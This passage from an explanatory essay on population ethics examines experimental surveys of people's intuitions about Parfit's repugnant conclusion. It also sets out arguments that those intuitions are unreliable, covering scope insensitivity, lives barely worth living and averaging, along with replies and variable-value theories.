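Spears asked about reasons, which a couple can weigh and then set aside. People seem to become much more cautious when they must imagine creating people who suffer. In a pilot with 172 participants, Caviola and colleagues described a button that would create a world containing ten people who generally suffer, and asked how many generally happy people the world would also have to contain before the participant would push the button. The median answer was 1,000, or a hundred happy people for each one who suffers. In Study 1a, which didn't ask participants to imagine taking any action, three happy people for each one who suffers were enough.

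Part of that gap may come from the form of the question, as Caviola and colleagues accept. An open-ended question encourages large round numbers, whereas a percentage cannot go above 100. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect if people think it wrong to cause suffering even for the sake of a better outcome. In a 2001 pilot with only 14 participants, the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman described a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. Everyone refused to press it, and all but one said that no number of beneficiaries would be enough. People who gave symmetrical ratings in Study 2a might therefore still say that creating a miserable person is forbidden while creating a happy one is optional.

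### Dividing a health budget

In Allanson and Robson's experiment, each participant acted as a planner for 22 rounds, dividing a budget between two groups of millions of people who would all live for 80 years. Spending raised a group's health on a scale from 0 (the worst health imaginable) to 100 (the best), but often did more for one group than for the other.

Both groups existed in the first ten rounds, which measured how much total health a participant would give up for equality. In the other twelve, the second group did not exist yet, and the participant first decided whether to create it and then how to divide the budget. Its members started at 0, so giving them decent health usually meant spending less on the existing group. Participants created the second group in 769 of 1,380 decisions. Six participants never created it, and 19 always did.

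Allanson and Robson then looked for the formula that best fitted each person's choices:

W = N^β × (h − τ)

Here N is the number of people and τ is the critical level. The value of β is 1 for someone who maximises total welfare, 0 for someone who maximises average welfare, and in between for someone who combines the two aims. The term h is the level of health that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it, so it falls when health is unequal.

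The estimates cover fewer people than the headline sample. Of the 144 people who started, 6 did not finish and 23 did badly on the comprehension questions, which left 115. Allanson and Robson then dropped another 36 from the main estimates because the model predicted their choices no better than chance. The percentages therefore describe 79 people:

| | Average welfare | Mixture | Total welfare | All |
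|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical level of zero | 1.3% | 5.1% | 39.2% | 45.6% |
| Positive critical level | 20.3% | 10.1% | 24.1% | 54.4% |
| All | 21.5% | 15.2% | 63.3% | 100% |

The largest group, 31 of the 79 (39.2%), combined total welfare with a critical level of zero, the combination that leads to the repugnant conclusion. *Experimental estimation of preferences on population health ethics* (2026), the journal version, reports the same percentage. The group was 27% of all 115 participants, and some of the participants left out of the 79 may have had consistent views that the formula cannot express.

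This result is less favourable to the total view, and closer to that of Study 3d, than it first appears, because the model adjusts "total welfare" for participants' aversion to inequality instead of simply summing welfare. All but one of the 79 participants were averse to inequality, most of them strongly. For someone with the median level of aversion, a population split equally between 100 and 10 is about as good as one in which everyone is at 10.2. If this person has a critical level of zero and maximises total welfare, a thousand people at 100 are worth 100,000, but adding another thousand at 10 reduces the value to about 20,500. This person would therefore prefer the smaller civilisation, as participants in Study 3d did on average.

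Allanson and Robson used the estimates to predict how the 79 people would choose among four example policies. They predicted that 92.4% would favour a policy that gave three people health levels of 40, 60 and 50. They predicted that none would choose the policy that added a fourth person with a health level of 10, although it had the highest total health.

Allanson and Robson also tested the repugnant conclusion with the formula by adding any number of people at level 1 to that last policy. For 42 of the 79 participants, no finite number would make the result better than all the other policies. For the other 37, a large enough number would, because h settles near 1 while N keeps growing.

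Neither figure directly measures opinions about Parfit's Z. In the hardest rounds, newcomers could reach only 7.5 even if they received the whole budget, so the result for lives at level 1 comes from the formula, not from participants' choices. More importantly, zero on this scale is not the neutral level. A life at level 1 could easily be worse than nothing, so someone who refuses to create billions of such lives may have no objection to Z. For the same reason, a positive critical level, which averaged 19.4 among the participants who had one, may simply mark the point at which a participant thinks life becomes worth living.

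## Arguments that the intuition is unreliable, and the replies

Even if most people prefer A to Z, a debunking argument could show that their preference is poor evidence that A is better. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) offers several such arguments. Huemer, who accepts the repugnant conclusion, thinks people recoil from it partly because they cannot grasp large numbers and partly because they underrate modest lives. Other writers suspect that people average welfare when they should add it, or that nobody has the experience to judge such cases by instinct.

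### Very large numbers

Z can outweigh A only by having an enormous population, and nobody can picture one. John Broome argued in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that tens of billions of people are "beyond intuition" even for the best philosophers (quoted in Pummer 2013, *Intuitions about large number cases*). Broome thinks we should rely on theory when the numbers are large, just as builders have to set their intuitions aside when they span a broad river (discussed in Jacobsson 2019, *The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases*).

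Huemer suggests that the mistake might happen because our feelings about an imagined world depend heavily on how well its people live, but hardly at all on whether there are a million or a billion of them. Since size is Z's only advantage, we judge Z to be the worse world.

The best-known evidence comes from a 1992 study by William Desvousges and others. As Caviola and colleagues describe it, people offered roughly the same amount of money to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. This is called scope insensitivity, the tendency to give nearly the same judgment when the number affected changes greatly. The finding applies to people who consider one number at a time, but anyone comparing A with Z sees both populations at once.

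Huemer adds that people underestimate how much many small amounts add up to. In a 1978 study, people were more willing to wear seatbelts when they learned the lifetime risk of injury than when they learned the tiny risk of a single trip. Huemer also asks us to imagine folding a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times. Most people guess that it would end up less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick. The seatbelt study is the better comparison to Z, because each extra life in Z adds the same amount, while each fold doubles the thickness.

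Pummer grants that we cannot imagine such large numbers but argues that we don't need to. His main example compares two years of excruciating torture for one person with mild hangnail pains that last a minute each and are each felt by a different person. About 525,000 of these pains make up a year. Many people think that the torture is worse than four years' worth of hangnail pains, and they remain just as confident at 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 years' worth. Pummer argues that if some number of hangnail pains would eventually seem worse, their confidence should start to fall as the number grows. Since it doesn't, they have reason to think that the torture would still seem worse even if they could imagine any number of hangnail pains. He thinks that most of this argument also applies to the repugnant conclusion.

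People probably would not notice their confidence slipping. Going from 4 years to 128 takes five doublings, while going from 4 years to a trillion takes about 38. Someone who would change their mind at a trillion might notice nothing in the first five. Pummer suggests that football fans may have a decent grasp of a crowd of tens of thousands, but reaching that number takes well under half of the 38 doublings. The bird study is also a problem for him, because it suggests that people can picture a number without it affecting their judgment. Two thousand birds are not too many to imagine, yet people offered about the same for them as for twenty thousand.

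A believer in the repugnant conclusion can try the same method in reverse. Ten thousand hangnail pains, about a week's worth, may seem worse than one second of torture. If so, 20,000 should seem worse than two seconds, and so on up to two years. Pummer replies that many people lose confidence that the hangnail pains are worse once the torture lasts for minutes or hours, well before the numbers become unimaginable. Huemer notices a similar shift with pleasures. A thousand years of mild pleasure seems better than one second of ecstasy, but some people think no amount of mild pleasure could be better than fifty years of ecstasy. Huemer says these people have trouble grasping how long the mild pleasure would have to last. The shift also fits the explanation Pummer would give, that they care about more than the ratio of mild pleasure to ecstasy.

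Gustafsson (2022), in *Our intuitive grasp of the repugnant conclusion*, also distrusts the intuition. On Jacobsson's account, Gustafsson blames the extreme trade-off we have to judge, rather than the large numbers as such. This avoids a difficulty for Broome, which is that people may react the same way to a version of the conclusion with no number too big to grasp. Andreas Mogensen, one of Caviola's co-authors, rejects the whole approach in *Against Large Number Scepticism* (2022). He considers scope insensitivity, the limits of the brain's basic number systems and people's stronger response to single victims than to groups, and concludes that none of this evidence should convince us.

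The population surveys also suggest that number-blindness is not the whole explanation. Study 3d compared 1,000 people with 2,000, and participants still leaned towards the smaller civilisation when the extra people lived at level 10. Pummer thinks most of us have a fair grasp of numbers under 1,000, so 2,000 may be a little beyond it, but people can know that 2,000 is twice 1,000 without picturing either group. In Study 3c, population size influenced participants more when the lives were bad than when they were good, which a general inability to grasp numbers would not explain.

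Number-blindness may still have contributed. When the larger happy civilisation in Study 3c grew from 100,000 to a million, the mean among participants told to reflect rose by 0.21 points. When it grew a thousandfold more, to a billion, the mean rose by only another 0.06. We would expect this if all numbers above a million felt alike, but also if participants believed that no number of lives at level 50 could be enough.

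### What a life barely worth living is like

Everyone in Z lives just above the neutral level, and Huemer doubts that we can tell such lives from ones just below it. He says we could easily mistake a life at −1 for one at 2. Small mistakes matter a great deal in a population as large as Z. Someone who pictures 2 trillion lives at level −1 instead of level 1 is judging a population with a total of −2 trillion, which the total view, like the intuition, ranks below A.

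Simplifying the imagined lives may not make the intuition more reliable. Suppose that people in Z feel one uniform, mild pleasure and nothing else. Huemer points out that we would find such a life boring and meaningless, and might react badly to it even though it is, by stipulation, slightly good.

According to Huemer, the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö suggested in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2002) that even privileged people in prosperous societies typically have lives only barely worth living. If that is true, life in Z, the vast population whose lives are all barely worth living, might be much like life in a comfortable suburb, and we recoil because we imagine something far worse.

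Petersen, in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, objects that Tännsjö makes the wrong comparison, that his claim about privileged lives is controversial, and that it fits only some meanings of "barely worth living". The first objection has force whatever we think of our own lives, because the repugnant conclusion is that Z is better than A, where everyone's life is excellent. Even if people in Z lived as comfortably as we do, Z could still be much worse than A. Cowie, in *Does the repugnant conclusion have any probative force?*, argues against both sides that we have no sufficiently clear sense of what a minimally good life is like. If Cowie is right, we should be less confident that Z is repugnant, but we also cannot defend Z by saying that its people live about as well as we do.

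Some survey participants misread welfare scales. In Study 3c, Caviola and colleagues asked 622 recruits how someone at level 0 would feel, and 159 answered wrongly: 96 said extremely unhappy, 46 said extremely happy and 17 said mildly happy. Someone who thinks 0 is the bottom of the scale might take 50 to be neutral. To that person, a billion people at 50 would have zero total welfare, so even the total view would favour the thousand people at 100.

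But this mistake did not produce the main result, because the researchers excluded all 159 people from that analysis. Including them gave the same pattern. In Study 3d, participants also had to accept that lives at positive levels, including 10, are worth living. Only 16 of the 613 recruits refused, and the researchers excluded them too. The others still tended to prefer the civilisation without the extra people at level 10.

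Participants may have accepted the stipulation but failed to imagine it. But they would have to misjudge a life at 10 by more than ten points, or a life at 50 by more than fifty, to think it worse than nothing. Misreading "barely worth living" could explain much of the reaction to Parfit's Z, but it doesn't explain well why people turn down a billion lives at 50.

### Judging by the average

When we compare A with Z, we may ask which we would rather live in. Huemer suspects that this question influences us even when we know it is the wrong one. It leaves out the vast number of people who get to live only if Z exists.

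One remedy, which Huemer credits to Tännsjö, is to compare the certainty of living in Z with a gamble that offers a small chance of living in A and a large chance of ceasing to exist. Suppose that A has ten billion people at level 100 and Z has 2 trillion at level 1. If all 2 trillion had an equal chance of a place in A, that chance would be 0.5%. Each person's expected welfare is then 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 from the gamble and 1 from Z, so Z is the better prospect. But this calculation divides the total welfare of each outcome by the same 2 trillion people, so it must agree with the total view. Someone who rejects the total view can reject this test for the same reason.

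Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may replace the hard question of how good a population is with the easier one of how good a single life with the same mix of happiness and suffering would be. The number of people would then not affect their judgment. Their evidence is that participants in Study 1a required nearly the same share of happy people in a world as of happy time in each life. This is weak support, since participants could have considered the two questions separately and thought the same share right for both.

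People seem to average when they judge lives, as they may when they judge populations. The psychologists Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi reported in 2001 that adding mildly pleasant years to a very happy life lowered people's ratings of it. They called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. Study 3d has the same structure but adds people instead of years.

A related effect, which psychologists call proportion dominance, appears in decisions about saving lives. In a 2006 study by Daniel Bartels, participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 (75%) to saving 230 out of 900 (26%), even though this meant saving five fewer people. Bartels found that the effect weakens when people reflect. In Studies 3c and 3d, reflection also made participants somewhat less inclined to judge by the average.

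The comparison with rescue is weaker than it looks. Nearly everyone agrees that it is better to save 230 people than 225, so we can call the preference for 225 a mistake. But people disagree about how much average welfare matters when comparing populations. Similarly, someone may believe that a short, brilliant life is better than one with a long and merely pleasant old age. To call that an error, we have to assume that a life is only as good as the sum of its moments. Caviola and colleagues say they are not claiming that the total view is more rational than the average view.

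This defence works much less well for the unhappy civilisations in Study 3d, where participants tended to prefer the one with an extra thousand people at −90. That preference serves no obvious value, and participants on average rejected the principle behind it. It is the best evidence of error in the surveys, and a habit of averaging would explain the answers for both happy and unhappy civilisations.

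It isn't clear what produces the habit of averaging. Caviola and colleagues suggest that the average may be easier to see than the total. In Study 3c, participants could read each civilisation's average directly but had to multiply to find the total. In Study 3d, however, people in the larger civilisation lived at two different levels, so participants had to calculate the average too, but they still tended to judge by it. Debunking the habit also wouldn't discredit everyone who rejects the repugnant conclusion, because someone who thinks, as Parfit did, that Z lacks the best things in life need not be averaging.

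### Unfamiliar problems

The psychologist Joshua Greene distinguishes fast, automatic emotional reactions from slow, deliberate reasoning. As Spears explains, Greene thinks we should rely less on automatic reactions when we face problems with which we have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience". Experience can train our reactions to familiar problems, but it would take what Greene calls a cognitive miracle for us to have reliable instincts about unfamiliar ones.

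Spears argues that population ethics is decidedly unfamiliar, so if Greene's principle applies, we should favour deliberate reasoning and give up some of our intuitions. He accepts that experiments cannot establish this on their own. They can show that a judgment is quick and automatic, but we need a further normative premise to conclude that it deserves less weight. He also says we would need considerably more evidence about how people make these judgments.

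Greene's principle could also count against the argument for the repugnant conclusion. That argument begins with the judgment that A+ is not worse than A, and nobody has any experience of adding billions of people to a world. A defender might answer that such premises rest on general principles and not on gut reactions. That may be true of the premise that "better than" is transitive, but it is less obviously true of the premise that adding happy people never makes things worse, which many people accept because it seems right when they imagine a case.

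There is also little evidence that reflection removes the reaction. In Study 3c, Caviola and colleagues told some participants to reflect, and even those participants preferred a thousand people at 100 to a billion at 50. Participants who did well on Spears's reflection test gave steadier answers, though not necessarily more accurate ones. In his 2016 article, after more than thirty years of thinking about the problem, Parfit was still looking for a way to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

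Reflection could even strengthen the reaction, because people who notice that a principle conflicts with their judgment of a case may abandon the principle. The Experimental Philosophy Blog lists a chapter by Schönegger and Grodeck on such conflicts in population ethics. Its title, *Concrete Over Abstract*, suggests that people tend to side with their judgment of the case. If so, most people who thought the matter through would reject the total view and keep their reaction to Z. But people may hold on to a judgment because the case is vivid rather than because the judgment is correct.

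### How much depends on the intuition

None of these arguments shows that Z is better than A. For that, Huemer relies on a version of the mere addition paradox that closes the gap in Parfit's. Huemer makes the original people slightly better off when the others join them, so that A+ seems positively better than A:

| World | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
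| A+ | 1 million at 101, 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | 100 million at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

Everyone in A gains from the move to A+, and the added people have lives worth living. Z has the same number of people as A+, with higher total and average welfare and no inequality. If A+ is better than A, and Z is better than A+, then Z is better than A. Anyone who denies that conclusion must reject one of the two comparisons or deny that "better than" is transitive. So even if every debunking argument fails, the reaction to Z has to be strong enough to outweigh one of these claims.

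It also matters whether the rival theories escape. Variable-value views are a compromise on which each extra person counts for less as the population grows. One version multiplies average welfare by a power of the population size:

V = average × N^α

Here α works like β in Allanson and Robson's formula, running from 0 for the average view to 1 for the total view. In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) ask how large α must be for adding one very good life, such as that of a professor in a rich country today, not to make the world worse. They suppose humanity has a future so long and prosperous that the average person across all of history is three times as well off as the professor. Adding the professor then lowers the average slightly, and α must be at least 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, for the larger population to make up for it.

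But with α at 0.67, about 31.7 million people at level 0.1 are better than 1,000 people at level 100. On the total view, just over a million people at 0.1 would be enough. The compromise requires more people, but still fewer than live in many countries. If the average person is instead five times as well off as the professor, α must be at least 0.8, and 5.6 million people are enough.

Strictly speaking, some variable-value views avoid the repugnant conclusion, because that conclusion is about *any* population with excellent lives. Spears and Stefánsson reply that people who find the general claim repugnant should find these cases repugnant too. The average view avoids these cases, but only by implying that the professor's life makes the world worse.

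The average view also has repugnant implications if we count cases where people are added to a population that the choice does not affect, as Budolfson and Spears think we should. Suppose 1,000 people live at level −100 whatever we do. Adding ten people at level 100 would raise the average to about −98, while adding 1,000 people at level 1 would raise it to −49.5. The average view therefore favours the thousand lives barely worth living over the ten excellent ones. We don't know whether most people would find this as repugnant as Parfit's Z, because none of the surveys asked about such a case.

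In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists, including Stéphane Zuber, Spears, Budolfson and Gustafsson, published a joint statement in *Utilitas*. They agreed that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. This claim is weaker than Huemer's, and someone could accept it and still believe that A is better than Z.
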